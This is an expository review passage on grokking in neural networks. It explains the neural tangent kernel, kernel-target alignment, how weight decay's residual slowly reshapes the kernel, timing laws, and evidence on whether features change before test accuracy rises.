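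The problem also arises with other activation functions. A theorem in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) covers every kernel that depends only on the lengths of the inputs and the angle between them. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, such a kernel can fit at most a linear function when the number of examples is well above d but well below d². Fitting a polynomial of degree ℓ takes about d^ℓ examples. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) explains that this also applies to the NTKs of fully connected networks of any depth.

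Networks that learn features need much less data. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) gives a theorem for targets that depend on a single direction of the input. For a quadratic target, about D examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for a two-layer network to align its weights with that direction. The theorem assumes a specially designed training algorithm, so it doesn't guarantee that plain gradient descent will do as well. But it shows that feature learning can succeed with between about D and D² examples, while the initial kernel cannot. Kumar and colleagues expected to find grokking in this range.

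### How alignment depends on the weights

Over the whole input distribution, the numerator of kernel-target alignment is the average of y(x)K(x, x′)y(x′) over independent inputs x and x′. The target is an even function, so every term of K with an odd power of x or x′ averages to zero. Only the term with M remains. It equals ε² tr(AMA), where A, the average of y(x)xxᵀ, is (|β|²I + 2ββᵀ)/(2D²). Multiplying this out gives

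numerator = (ε²/4D⁴)[|β|⁴ tr M + 8|β|² βᵀMβ].

The paper has the same bracket but omits the factor of ¼, which comes from the ½ in the target.

Here tr M is the average squared length of the weight vectors, and βᵀMβ measures how much of that length lies along β. Suppose D = 100 and the weights turn towards β without changing their average squared length. The bracket increases from 108|β|⁴ at the start, when M = I, to 900|β|⁴ once every weight vector lies along β, so the numerator grows by a factor of 8.3.

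The numerator would also grow if all the weights became larger, so a rise in the numerator alone doesn't show that the weights have changed direction. The denominator contains the size of K, which also changes with M. With ε = 1 and w̄ = 0, the size of K grows by 42% in this example, and alignment rises from 0.035 to 0.21, a factor of 5.9. Alignment stays well below 1 even though the weights point in exactly the right direction. The factor x · x′ in K keeps alignment below 3/√(D + 8), or 0.29 for D = 100, however long the weight vectors become.

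Centering the target by subtracting its mean makes the change much clearer. The tr M term disappears, and the numerator becomes (ε²/D⁴)|β|² βᵀMβ. In the example, the centered numerator grows a hundredfold instead of 8.3 times. Nearly all of the initial uncentered numerator therefore comes from the target's mean, which does not depend on the direction of β.

### Where the test loss comes from

The test loss also depends only on w̄ and M. The network's error on an input is

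y − f = ½xᵀ(ββᵀ − αεM)x − α w̄ · x.

Squaring this and averaging over inputs gives three terms:

L = ¼[(|β|² − αε tr M)/D]² + (1/2D²)‖αεM − ββᵀ‖² + (α²/D)|w̄|².

The first term is the scale error, which is zero when the quadratic part of the output has the right overall size. The second term is the misalignment error, which is zero only if M has the right direction as well as the right size. The third term penalizes any linear part of the output. All three terms are zero when w̄ = 0 and M = ββᵀ/(αε).

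When α is large, Kumar and colleagues subtract the initial output from f, so this formula uses the change in M since the start of training instead of M. Zero loss then requires a change of ββᵀ/(αε), which shrinks as α grows, so a very lazy network could represent the target with almost no change in its kernel. But lazy training does not find that solution when there are too few examples.

Kumar and colleagues tracked the three terms in a run that used plain gradient descent without weight decay. At first, the training loss fell while the test loss rose. The rise came from the linear term, because the network was fitting a linear function, as the eigenvalues of K₀ would predict. With few training examples, a linear function can match many labels by chance, but this doesn't help on new inputs. The weights began to align with β around 1,000 to 2,000 epochs. The misalignment error then fell,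 the linear term shrank, and the test loss dropped. The weight norm increased in a run of this kind, so a falling norm cannot have caused the improvement.

The kernel may have started to change before its alignment started to improve. K contains the term ε(x · x′) w̄ · (x + x′), so it changes as soon as the network starts to build a linear function. That early change increases the kernel distance but adds nothing to the numerator of alignment.

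The amount of data affected the linear term as expected. With 50 training examples, the network kept its linear function and never generalized. With 120, the linear term rose and then fell, and the network grokked. With 500, the linear term stayed small throughout, and training and test loss fell together. Kumar and colleagues found the same mechanism when they also trained the output weights.

### Why a fixed kernel fails on parity and modular addition

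In sparse parity, the initial kernel does not distinguish the correct triple of entries from the others. The earlier run had 9,880 possible triples and 1,000 training strings. Over random strings, the product for one triple is uncorrelated with the product for any other. Kernel regression on 1,000 strings can only produce combinations of 1,000 functions, one for each string. If the kernel is fixed, these functions don't depend on the labels. A space of 1,000 dimensions can capture on average at most 1,000/9,880, or about 10%, of each product. Since the random initial weights favor no position in the string, this average applies to the correct triple too. The expected squared loss is therefore at least about 90% of the loss from always answering zero.

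Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, used a similar argument for modular addition. Renumbering the values of a, the values of b and the answers, each in a different random order, produces a table that is exactly as hard for a network to learn as the original. This is because the input coding ignores the order of the numbers and the initial weights are independent draws from one distribution. They call a learning method with this property permutation-equivariant. They proved that gradient descent and Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, both have this property when training a two-layer network with squared activations.

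A kernel method uses a kernel chosen independently of the data. If the method is permutation-equivariant, it must on average do equally well on every renumbered table, and there are too many such tables for one small set of functions to fit. The theorem states that, for some constant C > 0 that doesn't depend on p, such a method trained on fewer than Cp² of the p² pairs has an expected squared loss over all pairs of at least half the loss from always answering zero.

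The appendix gives an explicit bound. As a fraction of the loss from always answering zero, the expected loss with n training pairs is at least

1 − 1/p − (n/p²)e^(2/(p−1)).

For p = 113 and 3,830 training pairs, as in the run by Nanda and colleagues, this is 0.69. Memorizing the training pairs and answering zero everywhere else would give 0.70. If the kernel method fits its training pairs exactly, its expected loss on the remaining pairs is at least 0.98, compared with 1 for always answering zero. These figures apply to the two-layer network. In the transformer, a and b share one embedding, so the argument must be modified somewhat.

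The initial kernel can nevertheless memorize the training data. Mohamadi and colleagues studied a version of the task in which the network judges whether a triple (a, b, c) satisfies a + b = c. They proved that if the network is wide enough, kernel regression with its initial NTK fits every training label. Together, the two results explain why training performance is perfect while the test loss is high.

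Ordinary training of the full network is also permutation-equivariant, so equivariance alone doesn't prevent generalization. Unlike a fixed kernel, the full network can adapt its kernel to the data. For networks that fit their training pairs with a large margin relative to their largest weight, Mohamadi and colleagues proved that about p^(5/3) pairs are enough to generalize, up to logarithmic factors. This is a shrinking fraction of the table as p grows, but at p = 113 it is still 21%, before any constant or logarithmic factor. The clearest evidence at this size is therefore the explicit lower bound for the kernel.

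That bound applies to squared loss, but grokking is usually defined by accuracy. A network that gave each correct answer a score of 0.01 and every wrong answer 0 would have perfect accuracy despite a loss of 0.98. Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture that a similar bound holds for accuracy but have not proved it.

### Giving a kernel better features

In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained a Recursive Feature Machine on addition modulo 61. This algorithm fits the training data exactly by kernel regression, gives more weight in the kernel to the input directions that most affect the fitted function, and repeats. Its kernels are not NTKs, but the first round shows how well an ordinary fixed kernel does. Test accuracy was near zero in that round and stayed there for about eight rounds before climbing to 100%, while training accuracy was 100% throughout.

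Mallinar and colleagues also tried supplying suitable features from the start by transforming the inputs with a random circulant matrix, in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place. An ordinary fixed kernel could then learn modular addition. The shifts encode the cyclic order of the numbers, so the kernel no longer treats all renumbered tables alike and the lower bound doesn't apply. The transformation also helped neural networks. When trained on 17.5% of the table, networks with transformed inputs reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs, while networks with the usual inputs had not done so after 3,000.

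A changing kernel does not guarantee generalization. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) trained the same kind of machine on every pair modulo 61 except those of the form (a, a), which made up the test set. The machine learned features from more than 98% of the table, but its test accuracy was 0%. This training set is symmetric, because for every pair (a, b) it also contains (b, a). Moving one randomly chosen pair from the training set to the test set broke the symmetry and raised test accuracy to 98% with a Gaussian kernel. A quadratic kernel reached 91% only after 200 such moves. Moving any number of pairs together with their mirror images didn't help.

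### When the kernel changes

The theorems on sample size don't determine when the kernel changes in a real run. Kumar and colleagues give one reason to expect some change even during memorization. Near the lazy limit, the squared distance that the weights travel to fit the training labels y is about yᵀK₀⁻¹y, where K₀ is the initial kernel matrix on the training examples. The component of y along an eigenvector of K₀ with eigenvalue λ contributes to this squared distance in proportion to 1/λ. The weights therefore travel further when the labels match the initial kernel poorly, and the gradients, and hence the kernel, are less likely to stay constant.

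Lyu, Jin and colleagues proved in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that homogeneous networks with very large initial weights and very weak weight decay first behave like a kernel method and later approach a solution that satisfies the conditions for maximum margin. No comparable formula exists for the timing in networks of ordinary size and initialization. Kumar and colleagues say they have no precise theory of how long a network must train to pass from memorization to grokking.

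## Why does the kernel keep changing after the training data are fitted?

Pracher and colleagues show that weight decay in homogeneous networks leaves a residual on the training examples even when training accuracy is perfect. In their theory, this residual slowly changes the kernel until the network generalizes. If training on the squared loss alone brought the residual to exactly zero, the weights and the kernel would stop changing.

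### Weight decay leaves a residual

Let D be the degree of homogeneity, so that multiplying every weight by c multiplies the outputs by c^D. A network with one hidden layer and no biases has D = 2 if its units are ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Write σ = f − y for the residual and λ for the strength of weight decay. The loss is

½‖σ‖² + ½λ‖θ‖²,

and gradient flow moves the weights at the rate dθ/dt = −Jᵀσ − λθ. By the chain rule,

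dσ/dt = −Kσ − λJθ.

The product Jθ is the rate at which the outputs change when all the weights grow in proportion. In a homogeneous network this rate equals Df, and f = σ + y, so

dσ/dt = −(K + DλI)σ − Dλy.

At σ = 0 the right-hand side is −Dλy rather than zero, so weight decay pulls even a perfectly fitted network away from its targets. If K stays fixed, the residual settles where this pull balances the correction from the training data. Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue Λ, the fraction of the target that remains as error is

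Dλ/(Λ + Dλ).

With D = 2 and λ = 0.15, the fraction is about 9% (0.3/3.3) for Λ = 3 and 50% (0.3/0.6) for Λ = 0.3. The network therefore makes its largest relative errors on the parts of the target that its current features represent poorly.

Training accuracy can still be perfect, since even outputs at half their targets give the correct answer the highest score.

The λ in these formulas is much larger than the weight decay setting in the training code, because the code averages the loss over all examples and outputs. In the run on addition modulo 97, the setting was 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, the average covered 230,472 outputs, and the equivalent λ is 2.88. The network then fits at least half of the target along an eigenvector only if the eigenvalue is at least 5.76.

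Even without weight decay, a residual can remain for a long time after training accuracy is perfect, as in the runs by Kumar and colleagues. This residual can also change the kernel, but the timing derived below doesn't apply to it.

### The residual changes the kernel

Since K depends on the weights, the chain rule also gives its rate of change:

dKᵢⱼ/dt = −Σₖ Tᵢⱼₖσₖ − λ(∇Kᵢⱼ · θ), with Tᵢⱼₖ = ∇Kᵢⱼ · ∇fₖ.

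Huang and Yau (2019) developed a series of such equations in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*. The change in K depends on the three-index table T, the change in T depends on a four-index table, and so on. Pracher and colleagues use only the first equation. In a network with D = 2, doubling the weights quadruples K, and the last term becomes −2λK.

This decay term shrinks every entry of K by the same proportion, so on its own it would leave the kernel distance at zero. Any change in the shape of K must come from the term that contains the residual.

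That term can strengthen or weaken the kernel. Consider the network f = uw, with two numbers as weights, a single training input equal to 1 and a positive target y. Its kernel is the single number K = u² + w², and

dK/dt = −4fσ − 2λK.

While the output is positive but below the target, σ is negative and the first term makes K grow. If the output starts negative, the same term makes K shrink until the output becomes positive.

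In modular addition, Pracher and colleagues follow the kernel's strength Λ = uᵀKu along one wave u from the target. Let r and q be the components of the residual and the target along u, with q positive. Their simplified equations are

dr/dt ≈ −(Λ + 2λ)r − 2λq,

dΛ/dt ≈ −γr − 2λΛ.

The coupling γ measures how much a step that raises the output along u also raises Λ. In the two-weight network it is 4f. If γ is positive and the output is still below the target, the residual strengthens the kernel along u. The stronger kernel then reduces the residual, while weight decay weakens the kernel. For constant γ, these effects balance at

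Λ* = −λ + √(λ² + γq), r* = −2λΛ*/γ,

and Pracher and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is stable.

With γ = q = 1, λ = 0.15 and the kernel strength Λ starting at 0.25, the initial kernel leaves 55% of the target as error once the residual has settled. As Λ rises to its equilibrium of 0.86, the error falls to 26%. If the wave is not part of the target, q = 0, and once the residual is gone, weight decay halves Λ about every 2.3 units of time because the target doesn't sustain it.

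*Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) notes that in infinitely wide homogeneous networks under the standard NTK scaling (γ = 0), the kernel decays to zero in every direction, and so do the network's outputs. Networks scaled to learn features keep a nonzero kernel, which aligns better with the target when feature learning is stronger.

### How long the change takes

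Suppose the residual adjusts quickly to the current value of Λ. Then r ≈ −2λq/(Λ + 2λ), and substituting this into the second equation gives

dΛ/dt ≈ 2λ[γq/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ].

When decay is weak, the expression in brackets hardly depends on λ, so halving λ makes the process take about twice as long. The residual is also about half as large, but it acts for twice as long, so the kernel ends up in almost the same place. Without weight decay, this process would not start.

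In terms of the optimizer's settings, the relevant quantity is the slow time

τ = learning rate × weight decay × number of updates,

counted from the end of the initial fit. In the run modulo 97 the learning rate was 40, so one unit of τ took 1,000 updates. For weak decay the equation has a simple solution,

Λ² = γq − (γq − Λ₀²)e^(−4τ),

where Λ₀ is the strength at the end of the fit. The number of updates needed to reach any given strength below the equilibrium is therefore proportional to 1/(learning rate × weight decay).

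Similar time scales appear in several other theories. Lyu and colleagues found that the kernel phase of their networks ends at a time of about (1/λ) log α, where α is the scale of the initial weights. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* shows for a more general class of models that, as λ tends to zero, training first follows the path it would take without weight decay, then at times of order 1/λ drifts among solutions towards a smaller weight norm. *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L2 regularization* (2020), which did not study grokking, reported that the time to maximum accuracy was proportional to 1/λ. This scaling alone is not evidence of feature learning, because *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) derived the same dependence on learning rate and weight decay for linear models, whose kernels cannot change.

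### From smooth growth to a sudden rise in accuracy

Test accuracy jumps when the correct answer's score passes the highest wrong answer's score on many test examples at about the same time, even if the margins between these scores grow smoothly. To connect this to the kernel, Pracher and colleagues assume that each test margin rises steadily with the kernel strength Λ. Each test example then has a threshold, the kernel strength at which its margin crosses zero. Test accuracy at strength Λ is then the fraction of examples with thresholds below Λ, so it rises more sharply when the thresholds are closer together.

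For example, suppose γq = 1, Λ₀ = 0.25, the product of learning rate and weight decay is 10⁻⁵, decay is weak enough for the simple solution, and all thresholds lie between 0.70 and 0.72. Test accuracy then stays at zero for about 15,200 updates after the fit and rises to 100% over the next 1,400. The kernel strength nearly triples before the rise but grows by 3% during it. This pattern is the main theoretical reason to expect the kernel to change before test accuracy jumps.

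The result depends heavily on the thresholds. If they were spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.9, accuracy would start to improve after about 700 updates but would not reach 100% until about update 40,000. The theory does not derive the thresholds from the network or the task. Similar thresholds are plausible because the same set of waves determines the scores of all the examples, but confirming this would require measuring them.

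The argument also implies that some networks will never generalize. Weight decay lowers the equilibrium strength, and if the equilibrium is below the threshold, more training doesn't help. With γq = 1 and a threshold of 0.70, the cutoff is a weight decay of λ = 0.36. As λ nears this cutoff from below, Λ approaches the threshold very slowly, and the time needed to reach it grows logarithmically. Even stronger decay can prevent the network from fitting its training data. If the learning rate is too high, training becomes unstable instead.

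A higher starting strength should shorten the delay. Pracher and colleagues tested this prediction on 40 pairs of networks. Networks generalized sooner when the researchers pushed their kernels towards a trained network's kernel early on.

### Two grids of training runs

To test the predicted timing, Pracher and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 23 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The training set contained 368 of the 529 possible pairs. They ran one grid of these combinations on a feed-forward network with 256 ReLU units and no biases, and another on a one-block transformer. Both grids used plain full-batch gradient descent and a squared loss.

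They classed a run as grokking if training and test accuracy were both above 90% at the end, and as memorizing if only training accuracy was. This definition doesn't require a delay between fitting and generalizing, so some runs classed as grokking may have generalized almost as soon as they fitted the training data. For each weight decay setting, they placed the boundary between the highest learning rate that led to memorization and the next one up, which led to grokking. If generalization requires a fixed amount of slow time, the learning rate at the boundary should be proportional to 1/(weight decay), which is a line of slope −1 on logarithmic axes.

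| | Feed-forward network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 84 × 90 = 7,560 | 42 × 45 = 1,890 |
| Updates per run | 24,000 | 60,000 |
| Learning rates | 0.1 to 100 | 0.005 to 1,000 |
| Weight decay settings | 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ |
| Slope of the boundary | −1.17 | not estimated (set to −1) |
| Slow time τ at the boundary | 2.6 | 1.0 |

The last row multiplies the fitted product of learning rate and weight decay by the number of updates. Both values are of order one, as expected if weight decay determines the timescale. In one feed-forward run well inside the grokking region, test accuracy first reached 90% at update 8,300, when τ was 2.3. In another run, where decay was too strong, training accuracy rose to 95% and then fell to 20%, as predicted.

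The slopes support the theory less well. For the feed-forward network, the measured slope of −1.17 means that doubling the weight decay cut the required learning rate by a factor of 2.25, rather than the factor of 2 implied by a slope of −1. The full equation, which also accounts for the approaching cutoff, gives a fitted slope of −0.90, or a factor of 1.87, so it departs from −1 in the opposite direction to the data. The transformer results can't resolve this discrepancy, because the fit to the 16 boundary points fixed the slope at −1.

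Pracher and colleagues also recorded when grokking began in each run that grokked, using a threshold of 10% test accuracy for the feed-forward network and 80% for the transformer. In both grids, the onset time was roughly proportional to 1/(learning rate × weight decay). They drew a line with the predicted slope for comparison instead of fitting one.

The choice of threshold matters because pairs were assigned to the training set by the difference a − b. Of the 161 test pairs, 115 are training pairs with a and b swapped, so a network could score at least 71% on the test set by memorizing the training pairs and swapping a and b. That would pass the 10% threshold but not the 80% one. All the runs in each grid share one initialization and one split of the data, so the thousands of runs map the effect of the optimizer's settings in detail but don't show how much the boundary varies between random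 seeds.

Other experiments have found a weaker dependence on weight decay and learning rate. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted a power law to 297 runs that grokked. In this fit, doubling the weight decay shortens the time to generalization by a factor of about 1.6, and doubling the learning rate shortens it by about 1.4, whereas the theory of Pracher and colleagues predicts a factor of 2 for each. Doubling the fraction of data used for training shortens it by a factor of 4.1. The theory has no explicit term for the amount of data, which can affect the timing only through quantities such as γ and the thresholds.

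### What the grids do not test

Pracher and colleagues did not measure the kernel in these runs, so the grids tested timing but not kernel growth. They inferred the kernel's strength by adjusting four numbers to fit the theoretical curve to 53 points on the feed-forward boundary. In rescaled units, the fitted strength is 0.92818 at the start of the slow phase and 0.92849 at the generalization threshold.

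Taken literally, these values mean that the kernel begins the slow phase at 99.9% of its maximum strength, and that a rise of 0.03% separates memorization from generalization. A change that small would hardly count as feature learning. The fit also needs a correction factor that makes the process about 25 times slower than the original equation predicts. Pracher and colleagues treat the fitted strengths as effective values and say that the fit does not determine how much the kernel grows. Their direct evidence for kernel growth comes from another run, in which periodic structure in the label kernel strengthened after the network had fitted its training data.

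The simplified equations also assume that the coupling γ is positive and changes slowly compared with the residual. Homogeneity doesn't guarantee either condition. In the two-weight network, γ = 4f, so it is negative when the output has the wrong sign and grows along with the output. Pracher and colleagues give a formula for calculating γ from the measured values of Λ and r in a real run, but they report no such measurements.

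Theory gives reasons to expect a positive sign. Shan and Bordelon (2021) derived growing alignment between the kernel and the target in deep linear networks and two-layer ReLU networks in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) analyzed a two-layer network after its output layer has fitted the labels using random hidden features. Without weight decay, the gradient reaching the hidden layer then fades to zero. With weak weight decay and a wide hidden layer, it approaches a small positive multiple of ỸỸᵀF, where F contains the hidden activations and Ỹ contains the labels with their mean removed.

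Following that gradient increases ‖ỸᵀF‖², the numerator of centered kernel-target alignment for the last-layer kernel FFᵀ. In this setting, the residual left by weight decay therefore drives the features towards the labels. In experiments on addition modulo 71 with 15 seeds, Tian found grokking with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not with zero. In the analysis, however, the same useful gradient also appears briefly at the start of training without decay, so decay is only one way of producing it.

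The theory also assumes that one wave can represent the whole target. The target for addition modulo 23 contains 11 nonzero frequencies in equal amounts, so there is no reason to expect the residual to lie mainly along one of them. The equations could still describe each wave separately if the residual along one had little effect on the kernel's strength along another. The symmetry of modular addition makes this plausible, and Pracher and colleagues chose a training set that preserves much of that symmetry, but they note that their theory neglects interactions between waves.

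The transformer is not homogeneous, so the exact factor of D in the residual equation does not apply to it. The equation for dK/dt still contains the residual for any differentiable network, but the effect of weight decay on K depends on the architecture. The similar time scale in the transformer grid is an experimental finding that the theory makes plausible but does not prove.

### From training outputs to test outputs

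Λ describes how easily the network can change its outputs on the training examples. To explain grokking, the theory also needs a link from Λ to the test outputs, but it uses a threshold in place of that link. *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (Amir, 2026) studies the link directly.

In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) divide the possible patterns of error on the training outputs into a signal channel, where training reduces the loss, and a reservoir, where it does not. They prove that patterns in the reservoir can't affect any test output. In their account, grokking occurs when the evolving kernel moves a useful pattern from the reservoir into the signal channel. Pracher and colleagues give a similar account, in which the largest relative errors lie along weak directions of the kernel that later grow stronger.

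Amir splits the effect of a training pattern on the test outputs into two factors. Mobility is the amount by which training reduces the loss along the pattern. Transfer efficiency is the squared movement of the test outputs per unit of that reduction. A pattern can have little effect because either factor is small. A large effect can still raise the test loss, which falls only if the outputs move in roughly the right direction and don't overshoot too far. With a single test output, the movement has to be towards the target and less than twice the current error.

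If Λ grows, mobility along that direction tends to increase, but transfer efficiency may not. The two theories also treat the residual differently. The equations Amir uses contain no weight decay, so with a fixed kernel the error along every direction with a nonzero eigenvalue eventually disappears, leaving no permanent residual to change the kernel.

Amir also proves that a long delay and a sharp jump can occur with a kernel that never changes. The example has two training outputs, a fast one with kernel eigenvalue κ₁ and a slow one with a smaller eigenvalue κ₂. The slow output contributes little to the training loss but controls the test predictions. The score for a test input z, which should have the same sign as z, is

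z(1 − 2e^(−κ₂t)) + ¼e^(−κ₁t).

With κ₁ = 1 and κ₂ = 0.1, all test predictions are wrong until time 6.85 and all are correct by time 7.01, while the test loss falls by only about 3% in that interval. As κ₂ tends to zero, the delay becomes arbitrarily long and the jump in accuracy arbitrarily short.

Accuracy can rise suddenly when many test examples cross the decision boundary at about the same time. This can happen with or without feature learning, so the shape of the accuracy curve can't show whether the network has learned features. Amir chose the test scores to produce this effect and does not suggest that ordinary networks' outputs follow this pattern. For modular addition, the lower bound by Mohamadi and colleagues is a separate reason to doubt a fixed-kernel explanation, although it applies to squared loss rather than accuracy.

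Another theorem shows that training measurements alone don't determine test accuracy. If a linear model trained on two examples gives an input x a positive score throughout training, it gives −x a negative score throughout. When the correct label of the test input is positive, test accuracy is therefore 100% throughout training if that input is x and zero throughout if it is −x. The training loss, the weight norm and the kernel on the training examples are the same in both cases.

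Amir concludes from such examples that no formula based only on these training quantities can predict the time of generalization for every possible test set. In modular addition, the training and test pairs come from the same table and follow the same rule, so such an extreme mismatch is unlikely. But Λ is also measured only on the training examples, so its growth alone can't determine when grokking begins.

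## Does the kernel move away from its initial state before test accuracy rises?

The kernel often moves away from its initial state before test accuracy rises. Researchers have found early changes in the NTK of image classifiers, in the hidden activations of networks that learn arithmetic, and in how closely a transformer follows its linearized version. These findings contradict one reading of the lazy-to-rich hypothesis but not another.

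On the strict reading, the kernel stays frozen until grokking begins, so a plot of its distance from its initial state would stay near zero throughout the long plateau in test accuracy and rise at the end. On the weaker reading, the kernel may change at any time, but the features that solve the task arrive well after the network has fitted its training data. The kernel could then move any distance during the plateau, but it would be poorly suited to the task for much of that time.

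The work of Kumar and colleagues offers some support for both readings. They hypothesized that the memorizing solutions in earlier grokking experiments came from lazy training, and that the linear approximation breaks down late, as the network begins to grok. This is close to the strict reading, but they also expected some early change in the kernel when it matches the labels poorly, and they claimed only that grokking can arise in this way.

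### The kernel moves early on images

Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues (2024) made the first direct challenge to the strict reading in *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry*. They measured kernel distance in networks that grokked on image classification tasks, and found that the NTK had moved significantly away from its initial state before test performance improved. Kernel distance is unaffected by changes in the kernel's overall size, so the result reflects a change in the kernel's shape, which larger or smaller gradients alone can't explain.

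They concluded that rich training can begin before generalization, and looked for a quantity that changes at the same time as test performance. One such quantity was manifold capacity, a measure from theoretical neuroscience. The activations of all examples with one label form a group, and capacity is the number of such groups a linear classifier can separate per dimension of the representation. It is high when the groups are compact and point in different directions. In the networks that grokked, capacity rose rapidly at the same time as test performance, but it had no such sharp rise when generalization wasn't delayed.

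Zheng and colleagues suggest that representational geometry may therefore explain grokking better than movement of the NTK does. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because capacity is calculated using the labels and kernel distance isn't. A network that learned to group images by an irrelevant property, such as brightness, would increase its kernel distance without necessarily improving its capacity. Capacity might track generalization more closely only because it uses the labels. Comparing it with kernel-target alignment, which also uses them, would be fairer.

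### Hidden activations change before the onset

*Two Speeds of Learning* extends the challenge to modular addition, permutation composition and sparse parity, with a feed-forward network and a transformer for each task and three random seeds for each combination. The main measure is the critical dimension of the last hidden layer's activations, which is inversely related to manifold capacity. To find it, one projects the activations for two labels onto a random subspace and checks whether a linear classifier can still tell the labels apart. If p(n) is the probability that it can do so in n dimensions, and N is the size of the layer, the critical dimension is

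N_crit = Σₙ (1 − p(n)), for n from 1 to N.

This is roughly the number of dimensions at which the classifier succeeds half the time.

The calculation uses 30 examples per label. Two groups of 30 random points have a critical dimension of about 30, because a linear classifier in n dimensions can usually separate up to about 2n random points, whatever their labels. If all examples with the same label had identical activations, the critical dimension would be about 1.

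A low critical dimension means that the labels remain distinguishable when the data are projected in almost any direction, which is a stronger condition than having one good classifier. For example, if two classes have means at −1 and 1 on one axis and a standard deviation of 0.5 along it, the best linear classifier gets 98% of examples right, however widely the classes spread along a second axis. But after projection onto a line at 45° to both axes, the best possible accuracy is 92% if the second standard deviation is also 0.5, and 58% if it is 5. In two-layer networks with five settings ranging from lazy to rich, critical dimension ranked all five correctly throughout training, so it is a reasonable measure of feature learning.

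In a feed-forward network trained on 6,000 of the 14,400 possible compositions of two permutations, critical dimension fell gradually throughout training. The strict reading implies that it should have stayed near its initial value until the onset and then dropped sharply. Across the six combinations of task and network, roughly 20–80% of the total fall on training examples and 5–50% of the fall on test examples came before the onset. For example, if critical dimension started at 30, was 25 at the onset and ended at 10, 25% of the fall would have come before the onset.

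The onset here is the first checkpoint where smoothed test accuracy passes 5% of its eventual maximum (or 60% accuracy for parity) and stays above that level for at least three checkpoints. A higher threshold would put more of the fall before the onset. But these shares include the period when the network was still fitting its training data, so some of the early fall came before the plateau. The figures for the parity transformer are the least reliable, since only one of its three seeds clearly grokked.

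The results on test examples are more informative than those on training examples. A network can bring together training examples that have the same answer by memorizing them, which would lower critical dimension on the training set without any progress on the rule. Memorization would not do this for unseen examples, so the early fall on test examples suggests that some useful features were already forming. But 50–95% of that fall came after the onset, and at the upper end of this range the strict reading is nearly right.

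Critical dimension describes representations, not the NTK, but it depends only on the inner products between activations, because the random projections favor no direction. These inner products make up the last-layer NTK, so critical dimension could not have fallen if that kernel had kept its shape. The last-layer part of the NTK must therefore have changed before the onset.

This doesn't show how far the full NTK moved. A large component shared by all examples can keep kernel distance small even if the differences that separate the labels change a lot. Changes to the last layer's weights can also alter the full NTK without changing critical dimension.

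Critical dimension falls gradually, while capacity on images rises rapidly. This could be partly because the two measures use different scales. For two groups, capacity is 2/N_crit, where N_crit is the critical dimension, so a steady fall in critical dimension produces an accelerating rise in capacity. If critical dimension falls at a steady rate from 30 to 5, capacity has completed only 14% of its rise halfway through that fall.

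On images, the early change can even make the network's features worse. *Two Speeds of Learning* re-examines a known example of grokking on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The network learns from only 1,000 images, and its initial weights are six times their usual size. Before the onset, critical dimension rose and accuracy fell for a linear probe, which is a new linear classifier trained on the network's frozen activations. With ordinary initial weights and 10,000 training images, both the long delay and the early deterioration disappeared.

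### A transformer leaves its linearization early

Before either of these studies, Kumar and colleagues found that the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which uses AdamW, departed early from lazy training. Its loss soon diverged from that of its linearization, the linear model obtained by holding the gradients at their initial values, but the transformer still grokked. In a task where one network imitates another, also with AdamW, the linearization tracked the imitating network only until the loss had halved.

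They attribute the transformer's departure mainly to weight decay. Lazy training requires weight changes that barely alter the gradients, but decay pulls every weight toward zero regardless of the effect on the gradients. This pull is strong in many grokking experiments. *Two Speeds of Learning* trained a feed-forward network on modular addition with a learning rate of 0.0005, a weight decay of 1 and 16 updates per epoch. With those settings, decay alone would halve a weight in about 87 epochs, and training lasted for 2,000.

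Decay alone cannot explain the transformer, because its weight norm rose sharply in the same early period. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the adaptive optimizer may have caused this increase, and say that the role of such optimizers in grokking is still poorly understood.

A network can also depart from its linearization without learning features, because weight decay can shrink K without changing its shape. If decay halves every weight in a homogeneous network of degree 2, the outputs fall to a quarter of their initial values, whereas the linearization predicts that they fall to zero. The network has left its linearization, but the kernel distance is still zero. Measuring kernel distance in the transformer would show how much of its early departure was a change in the kernel's shape.

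Because of this result, Kumar and colleagues call the lazy-to-rich transition sufficient but not necessary for grokking. It is sufficient only when their other conditions also hold, such as a suitable amount of training data. One clear counterexample is enough to show that it isn't necessary, and the transformer is a good candidate.

The strict reading is more plausible when weight decay is very weak, because the slow drift described in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* then comes long after the initial fit. That framework treats weight decay as a factor that can trigger or accelerate the transition to rich training. Strong decay acts on the network from the first step, so there is no reason to expect a clean separation between the initial fit and the drift.

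### Which reading survives

The strict reading does not hold for grokking in general. The kernel distances on images contradict it directly, and the critical-dimension results contradict it for the last layer. The transformer's kernel also moves early, which is less conclusive evidence against it. The strict reading may still be a good approximation for some networks, such as those with very large initial weights and weak weight decay.

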